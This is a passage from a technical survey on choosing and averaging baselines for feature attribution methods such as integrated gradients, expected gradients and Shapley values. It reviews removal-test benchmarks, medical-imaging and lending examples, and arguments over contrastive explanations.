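|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Average over random images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX image | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The averaging row uses expected gradients restricted to the target class, so even averaging within the right class did worse than a single closely matched baseline. The single baseline's advantage was clear when the classes differed in their objects but small when they differed in their scenes. Attribution per pixel with the GANMEX baselines was still slightly higher on the shared object than on the scene that distinguished the classes (1.027, where a value above 1 means more on the object).

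Shih and colleagues also argue that averaging over the training set does not solve the baseline problem, because objects appear in different places and the average image is often nearly uniform. This is a good objection to using the average image as a baseline, but it doesn't apply directly to expected gradients, which average attributions instead of images.

The preprint *GANMEX* (2020) reports in its appendix that class-restricted expected gradients did better than integrated gradients with GANMEX baselines on two measures that change one feature at a time. This was true on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. Training the generator took 5 to 23 hours per dataset, although producing a baseline afterwards took less than a tenth of a second. Shih and colleagues say the method has more trouble with datasets that have many classes, few images per class or large images.

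#### Healthy versions of the same patient

In medical imaging, choosing the right class of baseline may not be enough. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain tumour slides by comparing them with tissue from slides without tumours. They argue that random baselines may come from the same class as the input, and that the dataset mean favours the more common class. But their method also changes the attribution formula to explain a squared distance between outputs, so their results don't isolate the effect of the baselines.

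Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They generated healthy versions of diseased images and measured how much of the total attribution fell outside the region annotators marked as diseased. The table gives their results for pressure recordings from the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans, using healthy versions from one of their two generators.

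| Baselines | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| 50 random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 random healthy images | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| One healthy version of the input | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| 50 healthy versions of the input | 74% | 87% | 62% |

Restricting the baselines to scans of healthy people made almost no difference, probably because two people's scans differ in many ways unrelated to the disease. Using a healthy version of the same scan helped more. Averaging over 50 such versions changed little, presumably because they resemble one another. However, these percentages measure agreement with the annotators, and a classifier may use information outside the marked region.

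#### Unequal weights

Weighting the baselines is a compromise between choosing one and averaging them all equally. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) mask the highest-scoring pixels for each baseline and count how many it takes to reduce the classifier's score to a set fraction. Baselines that need fewer masked pixels get more weight. Compared with equal weights, this improved results on a similar masking test by 19 to 36 percent and overlap with the object by 6 to 19 percent across seven networks.

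Weighting improves results on the masking test partly because a masking test also sets the weights. Tran and colleagues used six artificial baselines, including black, white and random images, so it is unclear how much weighting would help with baselines from real data. The weights also differ between inputs, so two inputs may be compared with different mixtures of baselines. Because the result is still a single average, it can hide disagreement among the baselines with the most weight.

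### What to report beside the mean

An analyst who has saved the score for each baseline can report several summaries without rerunning the model. The summaries for the example at the start of this section are below.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation across baselines | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of baselines that rank it first | 50% | 0% | 50% |
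| Share of baselines that put it in the top two | 50% | 100% | 50% |

#### How often a feature enters the top-k set

The last two rows are top-k inclusion frequencies for k = 1 and k = 2. For n baselines, the frequency for feature i is

$$\pi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,i\in \mathrm{Top}_k(\phi(x'_j))\,\big],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the feature is in the top-k set against baseline j and 0 otherwise. It shows that B never ranks first but is the only feature always in the top two, so reporting a single value of k could mislead in either direction.

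These frequencies can stabilize with far fewer baselines than the averaged ranking needs. With 100 independently drawn baselines, their standard error is at most 5 percentage points, however close the average scores are. In the lender's half-and-half example, where it takes about 782 baselines to reliably rank income above savings, 100 would be enough to show that income and years in the job each rank first about half the time and that savings never do.

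The drawback is that each baseline needs its own accurate attribution. With 50 steps per path, 100 baselines take 5,000 gradient computations, compared with 100 for expected gradients with one random point per baseline. The frequencies also don't reflect the size of the scores. In the income example, the model's prediction for more than half of the baselines is nearly the same as its prediction for the person being explained. The feature that ranks first against one of these baselines explains very little, but it counts as much as capital gain does when capital gain lowers the prediction by 0.70.

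#### How widely the scores vary

The spread of the scores reflects their size. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the scores and checking their variance and interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) before relying on the mean.

The choice of measure matters here too. In the income example, capital gain scores zero in more than nine out of ten comparisons because neither person has any, so its interquartile range is zero. Its standard deviation is at least 0.14, nearly five times its average score, and would alert an analyst to the rare baselines that matter. But the standard deviation doesn't identify those baselines or show whether two features are important against the same baselines or, like A and C, against opposite ones.

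#### Separate rankings for groups

Separate rankings for groups of baselines provide that information, but they require a longer explanation and more sampling. The smallest group in the income example contains 2.1 percent of the baselines, so a random sample of 100 would include only about two from that group. Getting 100 would take a sample of nearly 4,800. An analyst who knows in advance which groups matter can use fewer baselines by sampling each group separately.

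The analyst also has to choose the number of groups. Merrick and Taly say that they chose five arbitrarily, after noticing that more groups gave greater precision but a less concise explanation. With one group, the result is the overall average, and with as many groups as baselines, it is the full list of single-baseline attributions. K-means returns the requested number of groups even if the scores vary smoothly, without natural divisions. Because it chooses groups to make the spread within them small, a small spread can make the explanations look more clear-cut than they are. Repeating the clustering with new baselines would show whether the same groups appear again.

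## Benchmarks of whether averaged rankings are more faithful

An averaged ranking that has stopped changing can still be wrong about which features the model relies on. A single black-image baseline also gives a perfectly repeatable ranking, without any sampling. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and they usually measure this by removing features.

### How removal tests work

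A removal test replaces the top-ranked features of an input with supposedly uninformative values and runs the model again. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The most common version, deletion, replaces one more feature (or batch of pixels) at a time and adds up the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Deletion}(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(u,i)}\big),$$

where x^(u,i) is the input after replacing the first i of its d features in the order u. Lower scores are better. Papers usually report an average instead of a sum. Insertion works the other way round, starting from an input that consists only of replacement values and restoring the top-ranked features first, so higher scores are better.

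The output for the lender's applicant is 30. Replacing income with 0 lowers it to 10, and replacing savings with 0 lowers it to 20, so a ranking that starts with income does better on this test than one that starts with savings.

Both scores combine results for every possible k, so they can improve even if the top five features stay the same. Someone who shows users five features would learn more from measuring how much the output falls when exactly those five are removed.

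### Early evidence in favour of averaging

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with other methods on 18 metrics, using synthetic data with correlated features. The metrics combine three choices: whether to keep or remove the top-ranked features, whether to rank by positive, negative or absolute score, and whether to replace the removed features with means, resampled values or values imputed from the other features. Higher is better on all 18. The table shows three of them: the first listed, the only one on which expected gradients lost to integrated gradients, and the one on which expected gradients led by the largest percentage.

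| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

The median lead over integrated gradients was about 2 percent. On the first metric, using a baseline at all mattered far more than using many.

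Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ from a one-tailed binomial test. This is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses, 19/2¹⁸. The test assumes that the metrics are independent trials, but they score the same methods on the same kind of synthetic data, so a chance advantage for expected gradients on one metric probably appears on several others. If the three ways of filling gaps count as one trial, expected gradients win six trials out of six, and the p-value rises to 1/64, or 0.016. If only the three ways of ranking count as separate trials, it is 1/8. A more convincing test would use many datasets and count each as one trial.

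Averaging also had little chance to help on this data, because the target was linear and averaging over baselines then amounts to using the average input as the baseline. A small win here may show only that the average input was a slightly better baseline than the one integrated gradients used.

#### Removing pixels from photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a removal test on 1,000 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. The test replaced the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or blurred versions of themselves and tracked the output for the correct class. Averaging attributions over baselines drawn from training images or from uniform noise outperformed most of the alternatives. When the test removed pixels by blurring, a single blurred copy of the photograph did equally well as a baseline.

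Another test covered a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. The article suggests this is because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph.

The article cautions that its tests used only one strength of blur and one level of Gaussian noise, and that neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a removed pixel contained. Removal also creates images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unusual rather than because it has lost evidence. Retraining the network on masked images would address this problem, but if two features carry the same information, the retrained network can rely on the one the original network did not use, which would make a correct attribution for the original network look wrong.

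The averages also use different kinds of image from the single baselines, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of using, say, training images.

### Does averaging overstate the background?

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue that expected gradients often overstate the importance of irrelevant background. They support this with example maps but don't measure how much attribution falls on the background. A classifier may also use the background, in which case an attribution map should highlight it.

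Their alternative still averages, but over a narrower distribution. They run the training images through the network and use k-means to group them by output, with nine groups for the VGG-16 network and seven for ResNet-34. To explain a new image, they find the group its output belongs to and average over representative images from that group, giving more weight to common types of image.

Yang and colleagues argue for nearby baselines because a path from a distant one crosses regions where the model behaves differently. In one of their examples, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. For the input (1.5, 1.5) and an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, although x₁ has three times as much influence near the input. They consider this misleading, but the scores correctly account for the change from the all-zero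 baseline, so the objection applies only if the user wants to know how the model behaves near the input.

This preference conflicts with Merrick and Taly's view that baselines with nearly the same prediction as the input are irrelevant. The conflict is smaller in practice because the experiment uses seven or nine groups to cover the thousand classes of photographs in ImageNet, so each group is still very mixed.

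Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 photographs. Integrated gradients used 20 steps from a black image, while expected gradients and local path integration each used 20 baselines with one random path point per baseline.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
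| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on all four scores, which supports averaging over many baselines rather than using a single black one. Local path integration improved on expected gradients by 10 and 4 percent on insertion, but by only 3 and 1 percent on deletion. Plain gradients had by far the best deletion score on ResNet-34, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that local path integration consistently outperforms all the other methods. On the same test, integrated gradients did worse than a random order, which raises doubts about the test as well as the method.

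Some of local path integration's lead over expected gradients may be sampling noise, since 20 draws are very few. Expected gradients improved with more gradient computations, but local path integration with five samples still scored better than expected gradients with 20.

### Giving unsuitable baselines less weight

Tran and colleagues object that expected gradients treat unsuitable baselines like suitable ones. In their weighted integrated gradients, the masking test from the previous section sets each baseline's weight:

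$$w_k=\frac{1/D_k}{\sum_j 1/D_j},$$

where D_k is the number of masked pixels it takes to halve the classifier's score with baseline k's ranking. If the ranking from a black baseline needs 1,000 masked pixels and the one from a white baseline needs 4,000, the black baseline gets 80 percent of the weight. A binary search finds each D_k without trying every possible number of pixels.

Across the seven networks, weighting the baselines lowered the average deletion score from 0.0575 to 0.0428 and raised the average overlap with the annotated object from 0.407 to 0.455. The overlap result is less circular, because the object outlines aren't used to set the weights. Leaving out every baseline whose weight was below a quarter of the average gave almost the same results, so the low-weight baselines added very little. Weighting was slower, taking 3.45 seconds per image instead of 0.60.

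Another experiment by Tran and colleagues is more informative about averaging itself. They took IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients that normally uses one baseline, and averaged it over their six baselines. IDGI weights each step along the path by its contribution to the change in output. The table shows the results.

| Version of IDGI | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
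|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.0695 | 0.532 |
| Six baselines, equal weights | 0.0526 | 0.612 |
| Six baselines, unequal weights | 0.0501 | 0.620 |

Equal averaging produced about 90% of the total improvement on both measures. At least for this method, weighting all baselines equally was a much smaller problem than using only one.

### A reference prediction instead of a baseline

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) avoid averaging over baselines in *FRInGe*. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to represent a lack of evidence. FRInGe changes the original image in small steps to move the network's prediction towards this reference, collecting gradients along the way.

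To plan the route, the method takes the square roots of the class probabilities. These form a vector of length 1, so every prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. If p is the original prediction and q the reference, the shortest arc between their points is

$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},\qquad \theta=\arccos\sum_c\sqrt{p_c q_c}.$$

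Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the target probabilities at each stage. At every step, the method adjusts the image to move its prediction toward the next target, while limiting how much the prediction and the pixels can change and discouraging speckled changes. Each pixel's score is the sum, over all steps, of its average gradient times its change in value, with the sign reversed so that the scores run from the final image back to the original.

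The scores account for the difference in output between the original image and the final one. FRInGe therefore still has a baseline image, but the algorithm produces it instead of the user choosing it. The predicted probabilities for the final image can also be far from equal, partly because of the limit on pixel changes.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including expected gradients, on six ImageNet classifiers. FRInGe's clearest gains were on an insertion measure that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence. It had the highest average of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, whose path gradually blurs the image.

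Two methods can rank the pixels identically and still get different scores on this measure, so it does not isolate the ranking. On ordinary insertion, which depends only on the ranking, BlurIG beat FRInGe by 0.563 to 0.492 on ResNet-18 and by 0.758 to 0.709 on Inception-v3. FRInGe also takes 44 to 319 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps.

Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may have done well because their tests also remove information by blurring. The blurred baseline may have had the same advantage in the test on 1,000 photographs.

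### The replacement value can decide the winner

Most models cannot run with features missing, so a removal test needs replacement values, just as integrated gradients need a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of replacement matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and repeated the deletion test on a ResNet50 classifier with 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The best-scoring attribution method depended heavily on the replacement. The same was true for a vision transformer, a different type of network, with nine replacements.

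Picard and colleagues also show that the problem occurs even in a linear model with weights w. Replacing feature i with zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so removing the features with the largest values of w_i x_i first gives the best deletion score. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline rank the features in exactly this order. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by w_i/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that plain gradients are optimal in this case. Their proof seems to have a sign error, because noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so the best order would start with the most negative weights. Their main point still holds, because the best order for zeros generally differs from the best order for noise.

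The same reasoning applies when a test draws its replacement values at random from a baseline distribution D. Removing feature i from a linear model then lowers the output by w_i(x_i − E[x′_i]) on average, which is exactly the averaged attribution for D. Averaging over D therefore gets the best possible score on this test, whether or not D was a sensible choice.

The rankings for the lender's model follow the same pattern, even though the model is not linear. The table gives deletion scores for three rankings from the earlier example, with replacement values from different past applicants.

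| Ranking | Baselines behind it | Low earner | Newcomer | Half and half | One low earner to three newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, years | Low earner, or half and half | **28** | 64 | **46** | 55 |
| Years, savings, income | Newcomer | 60 | **44** | 52 | 48 |
| Savings, years, income | One low earner to three newcomers | 53 | 46 | 49.5 | **47.75** |

Every ranking wins when the replacement values come from the baselines that produced it, and no other order of the three features would do better. An analyst who used the same past applicants for both the attribution and the test would find the ranking faithful in all four cases.

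#### Why insertion looks more stable

On ResNet50, insertion ranked the attribution methods much more consistently than deletion did, but Picard and colleagues warn against trusting this consistency. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation, and found that about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Insertion may therefore mainly favor methods that quickly make an image resemble the training data. Insertion's rankings were less stable on the vision transformer.

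Picard and colleagues combined the two tests by subtracting deletion scores from insertion scores, but the ranking of 12 attribution methods still depended on which of ten replacements they used. Yang and colleagues propose a similar difference to reduce the effect of unfamiliar images, so their measure may have the same weakness.

#### Looking for a better replacement

A good replacement value should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the standard values that Picard and colleagues tried did both. The network even labeled some images made entirely of replacement values with high confidence.

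Filling the removed part of an image with realistic content can restore the evidence. In one example, a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow around it. When the snow is removed, the program that fills the gap adds more snow, so the classifier's output hardly falls even though the attribution correctly marked the snow as important.

They propose generating, for each network, an image that brings the activity just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. This offered a better compromise between removing information and keeping images familiar. It doesn't establish that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct, because nobody knows which pixels a photograph classifier uses.

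### Which results remain informative

Removal tests are most informative when they give averaging no built-in advantage. Erion and colleagues' 17 wins came from tests that do give it one, because they replaced removed features with means, resampled values or imputed values, which all come from the data, as do the baselines for expected gradients. The blurring test on photographs is better evidence because it gave the advantage to the blurred baseline, and the average over training images still did about as well.

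Tests in which we know which feature the model uses avoid much of the problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the correct label. Removing the corner confirmed that a network with over 99 percent accuracy relied heavily on it. Expected gradients, which averages over many baselines, highlighted the corner, while an edge detector missed it but produced maps that looked more sensible to people. The example shows that averaging can find a feature the model uses, but it doesn't compare averaging with using a single baseline.

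In the GANMEX experiments with pasted-object images, averaging over images of the target class was more accurate than using an all-zero baseline but less accurate than using one closely matched image. Together with the results from Yang and colleagues, this makes a reasonable case for averaging over realistic baselines rather than using a black image. It gives no reason to prefer the average to a single baseline that suits the question.

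Analysts can make their own removal tests more informative by scoring each top-k set with several replacements, including some that match none of the baselines. For example, replacing the lender's values with zeros gives a deletion score of 10 for the income-first and years-first rankings and 20 for the savings-first ranking, which neither kind of past applicant produces when used alone as the baseline.

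## Arguments over what an averaged ranking means

A removal test that takes its replacement values from an attribution's own baselines tends to favour that attribution, so it can't show which baselines to use. The choice depends on what someone wants to learn from the ranking, and researchers disagree about whether averaging over many baselines usually provides that information.

### The case for averaging

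Erion and colleagues proposed averaging to avoid both an arbitrary baseline and the black-pixel problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains why a more carefully chosen single baseline doesn't solve both problems. The image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it still carries a lot of information about the input, so it can't represent missing information. A blurred copy of the input favours pixels that contrast with their neighbours. With a random noise image, some input pixels happen to be close to the baseline's values and get almost no attribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel has a 10 percent chance of a baseline value within 0.05 of its own. Averaging over many noise images removes these random gaps.

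Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, add a mathematical argument for averaging. They approximate the network by a polynomial around the input, in which each feature's score depends on its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, white pixels are 255 brightness levels away and black pixels are 0 away, so white pixels tend to look important whatever the picture shows. They call a baseline unbiased if it is about equally far from the input in every feature. Averaging over several baselines reduces the chance that one biased baseline dominates.

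Another argument for averaging is that a distribution over possible values seems to represent ignorance of a pixel's value better than any single value does. Someone who doesn't know the value has no reason to assume that the pixel is black.

These arguments hold only partly, because averaging shrinks the blind spot without removing it. Every baseline that shares the feature's value still contributes zero. If 90 percent of the baselines share it, the averaged score is a tenth of the average over the other 10 percent. Merrick and Taly therefore criticize averages over the input distribution for giving too little credit to common values. In a linear model, the blind spot moves to the baseline mean, so averaging over uniform noise gives credit to black pixels and takes it away from mid-grey ones. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A low score for a common value is reasonable when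 comparing an input with the population, because the value does little to set the input apart.

The claim that averaging limits any one baseline's influence holds for Shapley values when the model outputs a probability. Each score then lies between −1 and 1, so replacing one of 1,000 baselines changes an average by at most 0.002. But a small group of baselines can still dominate the average, as the rare ones with large capital gains did in the income example.

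Deng and colleagues recommend making baselines by adding random noise to the input, with a mean of zero and a small variance. They suggest that a large variance may explain why expected gradients sometimes fail. Rows of training data usually differ from the input by large and unequal amounts, so this argument doesn't support averaging over real data.

Narrow noise has a problem of its own. Suppose each baseline is x + ε, where the noise ε is independent for each feature and has variance σ². The difference x_i − x′_i is then −ε_i. The gradient at the input multiplies this difference, and since the noise averages zero, that part of the score cancels. For small noise, what remains is

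$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)\approx-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The averaged score therefore measures the output's curvature rather than its slope. The output of the lender's model has no curvature in any single feature, so all three averaged scores are exactly zero. Any ranking from a finite sample would be sampling noise.

The argument from ignorance has a different weakness, which is that an averaged attribution fills in the unknown features as if the known ones told us nothing about them. Known features usually do tell us something about the others, so the version of SHAP that fills in the unknown features conditional on the known ones fits the idea of ignorance better.

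Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between the two as a catch-22. Filling in some features without regard to the others creates impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it alone produces an input unlike any the model has seen, and the explanation then depends on how the model behaves on that input.

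Filling in features conditionally can require a separate distribution for every subset, which is over a million distributions for 20 features. It also makes scores depend on duplicated features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that average zero, and their product for the input is 6. Each feature then scores 3. Adding an exact copy of the second feature to the data doesn't change the model's outputs, but it breaks the tie and puts the first feature clearly ahead, with a score of 4 against 1 each for the second feature and its copy.

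### Justifying a distribution

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether choosing a distribution merely postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, and gives an example where it does. Someone who averages over single-colour images must still decide which colours to include, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any particular set.

Choosing a distribution can even make the problem worse, because it gives an analyst who wants a particular answer more ways to get it. The lender's two kinds of past applicant provide only two single baselines, but they can be mixed in infinitely many proportions. Some of these mixtures rank savings first, which neither single baseline does.

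The best defense of averaging is that a documented population can be easier to justify than a single invented baseline. A population such as "all applications received last year" has a source, dates and a rule for inclusion, so someone else can rebuild the sample or argue that it should leave out withdrawn applications. It is much harder to argue about whether zero is the right value for an applicant's missing savings. If the analyst has saved the scores for every baseline, a critic can also reweight them to see whether a different population would change the ranking.

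This reply works only if the analyst picks the population before seeing the rankings. Trying ten populations and carefully documenting the one with the most convenient result justifies very little. The reply also doesn't favor large populations as such, because a single baseline can be just as well documented if it is a real case, such as last month's forecast. And a population can be easy to describe but irrelevant to what the person asking wants to know.

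### Explanations as contrasts

Merrick and Taly start from that last problem. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. An explanation of a prediction should therefore begin with a contrastive question, "why this output rather than that one?", and use cases that received the other output as baselines. In their example, grading software gives a student's work a B+. The student should compare it with work that earned an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's work.

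Suppose the software adds up to 60 points for argument and 40 for citations, and that the student gets 58 and 30.

| Baselines | Average baseline marks | Score for argument | Score for citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 42 + 29 = 71 | 16 | 1 |
| A− submissions | 57 + 34 = 91 | 1 | −4 |

The first row explains why the student did better than the class, and the second shows what kept the work from an A−. More baselines would make each row more precise but wouldn't reduce the difference between them.

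Merrick and Taly say that the person asking for the explanation should choose the baselines deliberately, though in their case studies they chose the baselines themselves. This is hard for a rejected loan applicant who doesn't know what the options are. The lender will usually choose instead, and may prefer baselines that make the decision look reasonable. As a practical compromise, the lender could offer a few options in plain words, such as "compared with accepted applicants" or "compared with everyone who applied".

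#### Objections from Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual Shapley explanation contrasts a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the prediction for any actual case. In the hiring example, the model that requires both features returns 1 for half the applicants and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5, a score no applicant receives. The explanation for a hired applicant therefore compares their score of 1 with 0.5, a comparison no one would ask for.

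One can reply that comparing something with an average doesn't require an actual case that matches the average. A runner can be four seconds faster than her club's average even if nobody in the club has exactly that time. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that Merrick and Taly's version differs slightly, because it contrasts the prediction with the predictions for baselines from a chosen distribution. Each of those baselines can be a real person. The objection then applies mainly to readers who mistake the average of many comparisons for a comparison with a typical person.

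Real baselines don't guarantee realistic comparisons, however. Computing Shapley values involves running the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, and some of these mixtures may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on such mixtures. As a result, KernelSHAP makes these models look fair. Adding more real people as baselines would not expose the discrimination.

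Kumar and colleagues' second objection is that people don't want an average of all possible contrasts, because they find some much more informative than others. The paper describes a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. To explain why its wings are longer than another beetle's, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary for long wings and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

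Shapley values handle part of this example well. Suppose the beetle has both mutations and lives in the warm. Compared with a cold beetle with neither mutation, temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which matches the ranking people prefer. Compared with a warm beetle with neither mutation, temperature scores 0 and each mutation 1/2. If the baselines are a mixture of these two kinds of beetle, temperature ranks first only when more than half are cold. This change in ranking is reasonable when explaining how the beetle differs from the others in the sample, but it is a mistake when explaining why its wings are longer than those of one particular cold beetle.

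Averaging can also erase a ranking. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same score, however large its value. Suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (3, 2), and each baseline feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Averaged over the four possible baselines, both features get a score of 3.

| Baseline | Score for the first feature | Score for the second feature |
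|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Each baseline ranks one feature clearly above the other, but the average is a tie, and drawing more baselines will not break it. A defender of averaging can argue that the tie is correct, because replacing either feature with its mean makes the product zero.

### Baselines chosen for a purpose

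In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why. He rejects both the view that one explanation is best for everybody and the view that all are equally good. In his method, the analyst specifies the outcome to compare with, the features to hold within certain limits, and how the remaining features vary, then takes the baselines from the cases that fit.

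Watson also gives a good argument for averaging within such a group. Comparing a person only with the most similar case that had a different outcome relies too heavily on that case, which may be closest only because of measurement error. A list of hundreds of such cases would be hard to read, but averaged Shapley scores briefly summarize the whole group.

Watson applies the same reasoning to the dilemma that Kumar and colleagues describe. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can reasonably test it on impossible cases, such as teenage grandmothers. Someone planning a change in the real world needs a method that respects how features depend on one another. He considers neither approach better in general.

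To show how much purpose can matter, Watson imagines two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical records and therefore the same predicted progression of diabetes. Bert doesn't want to give up carbohydrates, and Ernie doesn't want to give up fat. Body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29 with baselines chosen for Bert, but 43 and 67 with baselines chosen for Ernie. Watson suggests that Bert's scores favour a low-fat diet and Ernie's a low-carbohydrate one. He uses the conditional version of Shapley values, so these scores are not averages over fixed baselines.

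Bert's scores add up to about 146 and Ernie's to about 129. Since their predictions are identical, the average prediction must be about 17 points higher for Ernie's comparison group than for Bert's. The men's food preferences aren't an input to the model, and it treats both men the same way. Readers who aren't told about the comparison groups could easily conclude that blood pressure is a bigger cause of Ernie's risk than of Bert's.

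Watson's rule for choosing among groups is harder to defend. In his example, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Suing is worth 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it isn't, while not suing is worth 0. If the defendant thinks the program is biased with probability p, the expected value of suing is 6p − 1, which is positive when p is above one in six. Watson compares high-risk defendants with 356 people aged 33 or under who had prior offences but below-median risk scores. In his reconstruction of COMPAS, the attribution to race differs more between Black and white defendants with these baselines than with the full dataset. Watson prefers this group because the stronger evidence of bias raises the expected value of suing, even though suing is the better choice under either explanation.

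If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, the expected value rises from 2.6 to 3.8 but the decision stays the same. Favouring explanations because they raise the expected value means choosing whichever comparison makes the case look strongest, whether or not it is accurate. A better justification for the group, which doesn't depend on the result, is that it consists of young people with prior offences who received low scores. A young defendant with a prior offence and a high score has good reason to ask what sets him apart from them. Choosing the group on those grounds before computing any scores keeps the useful part of Watson's proposal.

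### Baseline dependence as correct behaviour

If different baselines explain different gaps, changing the baseline should be able to change the ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026) build this principle into their classification of attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They call baseline dependence correct behaviour, and count it as a failure only if a researcher doesn't disclose the baseline or presents a baseline-dependent result as canonical.

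This rule resolves many apparent contradictions. Sarpong and Commey mention that integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and with an average baseline can disagree about the sign of most features' scores. Both results can be right, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. By the same rule, a bank that tells customers "these are your three most important factors" without naming a comparison is at fault even if its arithmetic is correct.

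Disclosure is not enough to make a comparison useful, though. An analyst could report the uniform distribution from the income example, and the ranking would still mostly reflect imaginary people with large investment profits. Sarpong and Commey don't treat all disclosed baselines as equally good either, since they say an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images. That judgement needs a standard of relevance, which their rule doesn't provide.

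Their table of failures and remedies also lists an expected baseline, meaning an average over a distribution, as a way to reduce baseline sensitivity. Yet it includes expected gradients among the methods affected. Averaging can protect against one unlucky draw, but the result still depends on the distribution used.

Sarpong and Commey end with a ten-item reporting checklist. For an averaged attribution, it includes the baseline distribution, the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty. None of the ten items specifically covers how much the individual baselines disagree, so a study could follow the checklist and still report a top-ranked feature that doesn't rank first against any single baseline.

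### What different users need

#### A comparison with a population

A loan portfolio manager may want to know why one applicant's predicted risk is above the portfolio's average. The averaged attribution fits this question because its scores add up to that gap. It doesn't matter that no borrower has the average risk, or that no single baseline gives the same ranking. The manager only needs enough baselines that are representative of the portfolio. A feature may score low if the applicant's value for it is common in the portfolio, even if the model relies on that feature heavily.

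#### A comparison with one case

Others already know which case they want to compare with. The banks in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, for example, want to explain the change between two forecasts of credit losses, when the loans, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' adjustments may all have changed.

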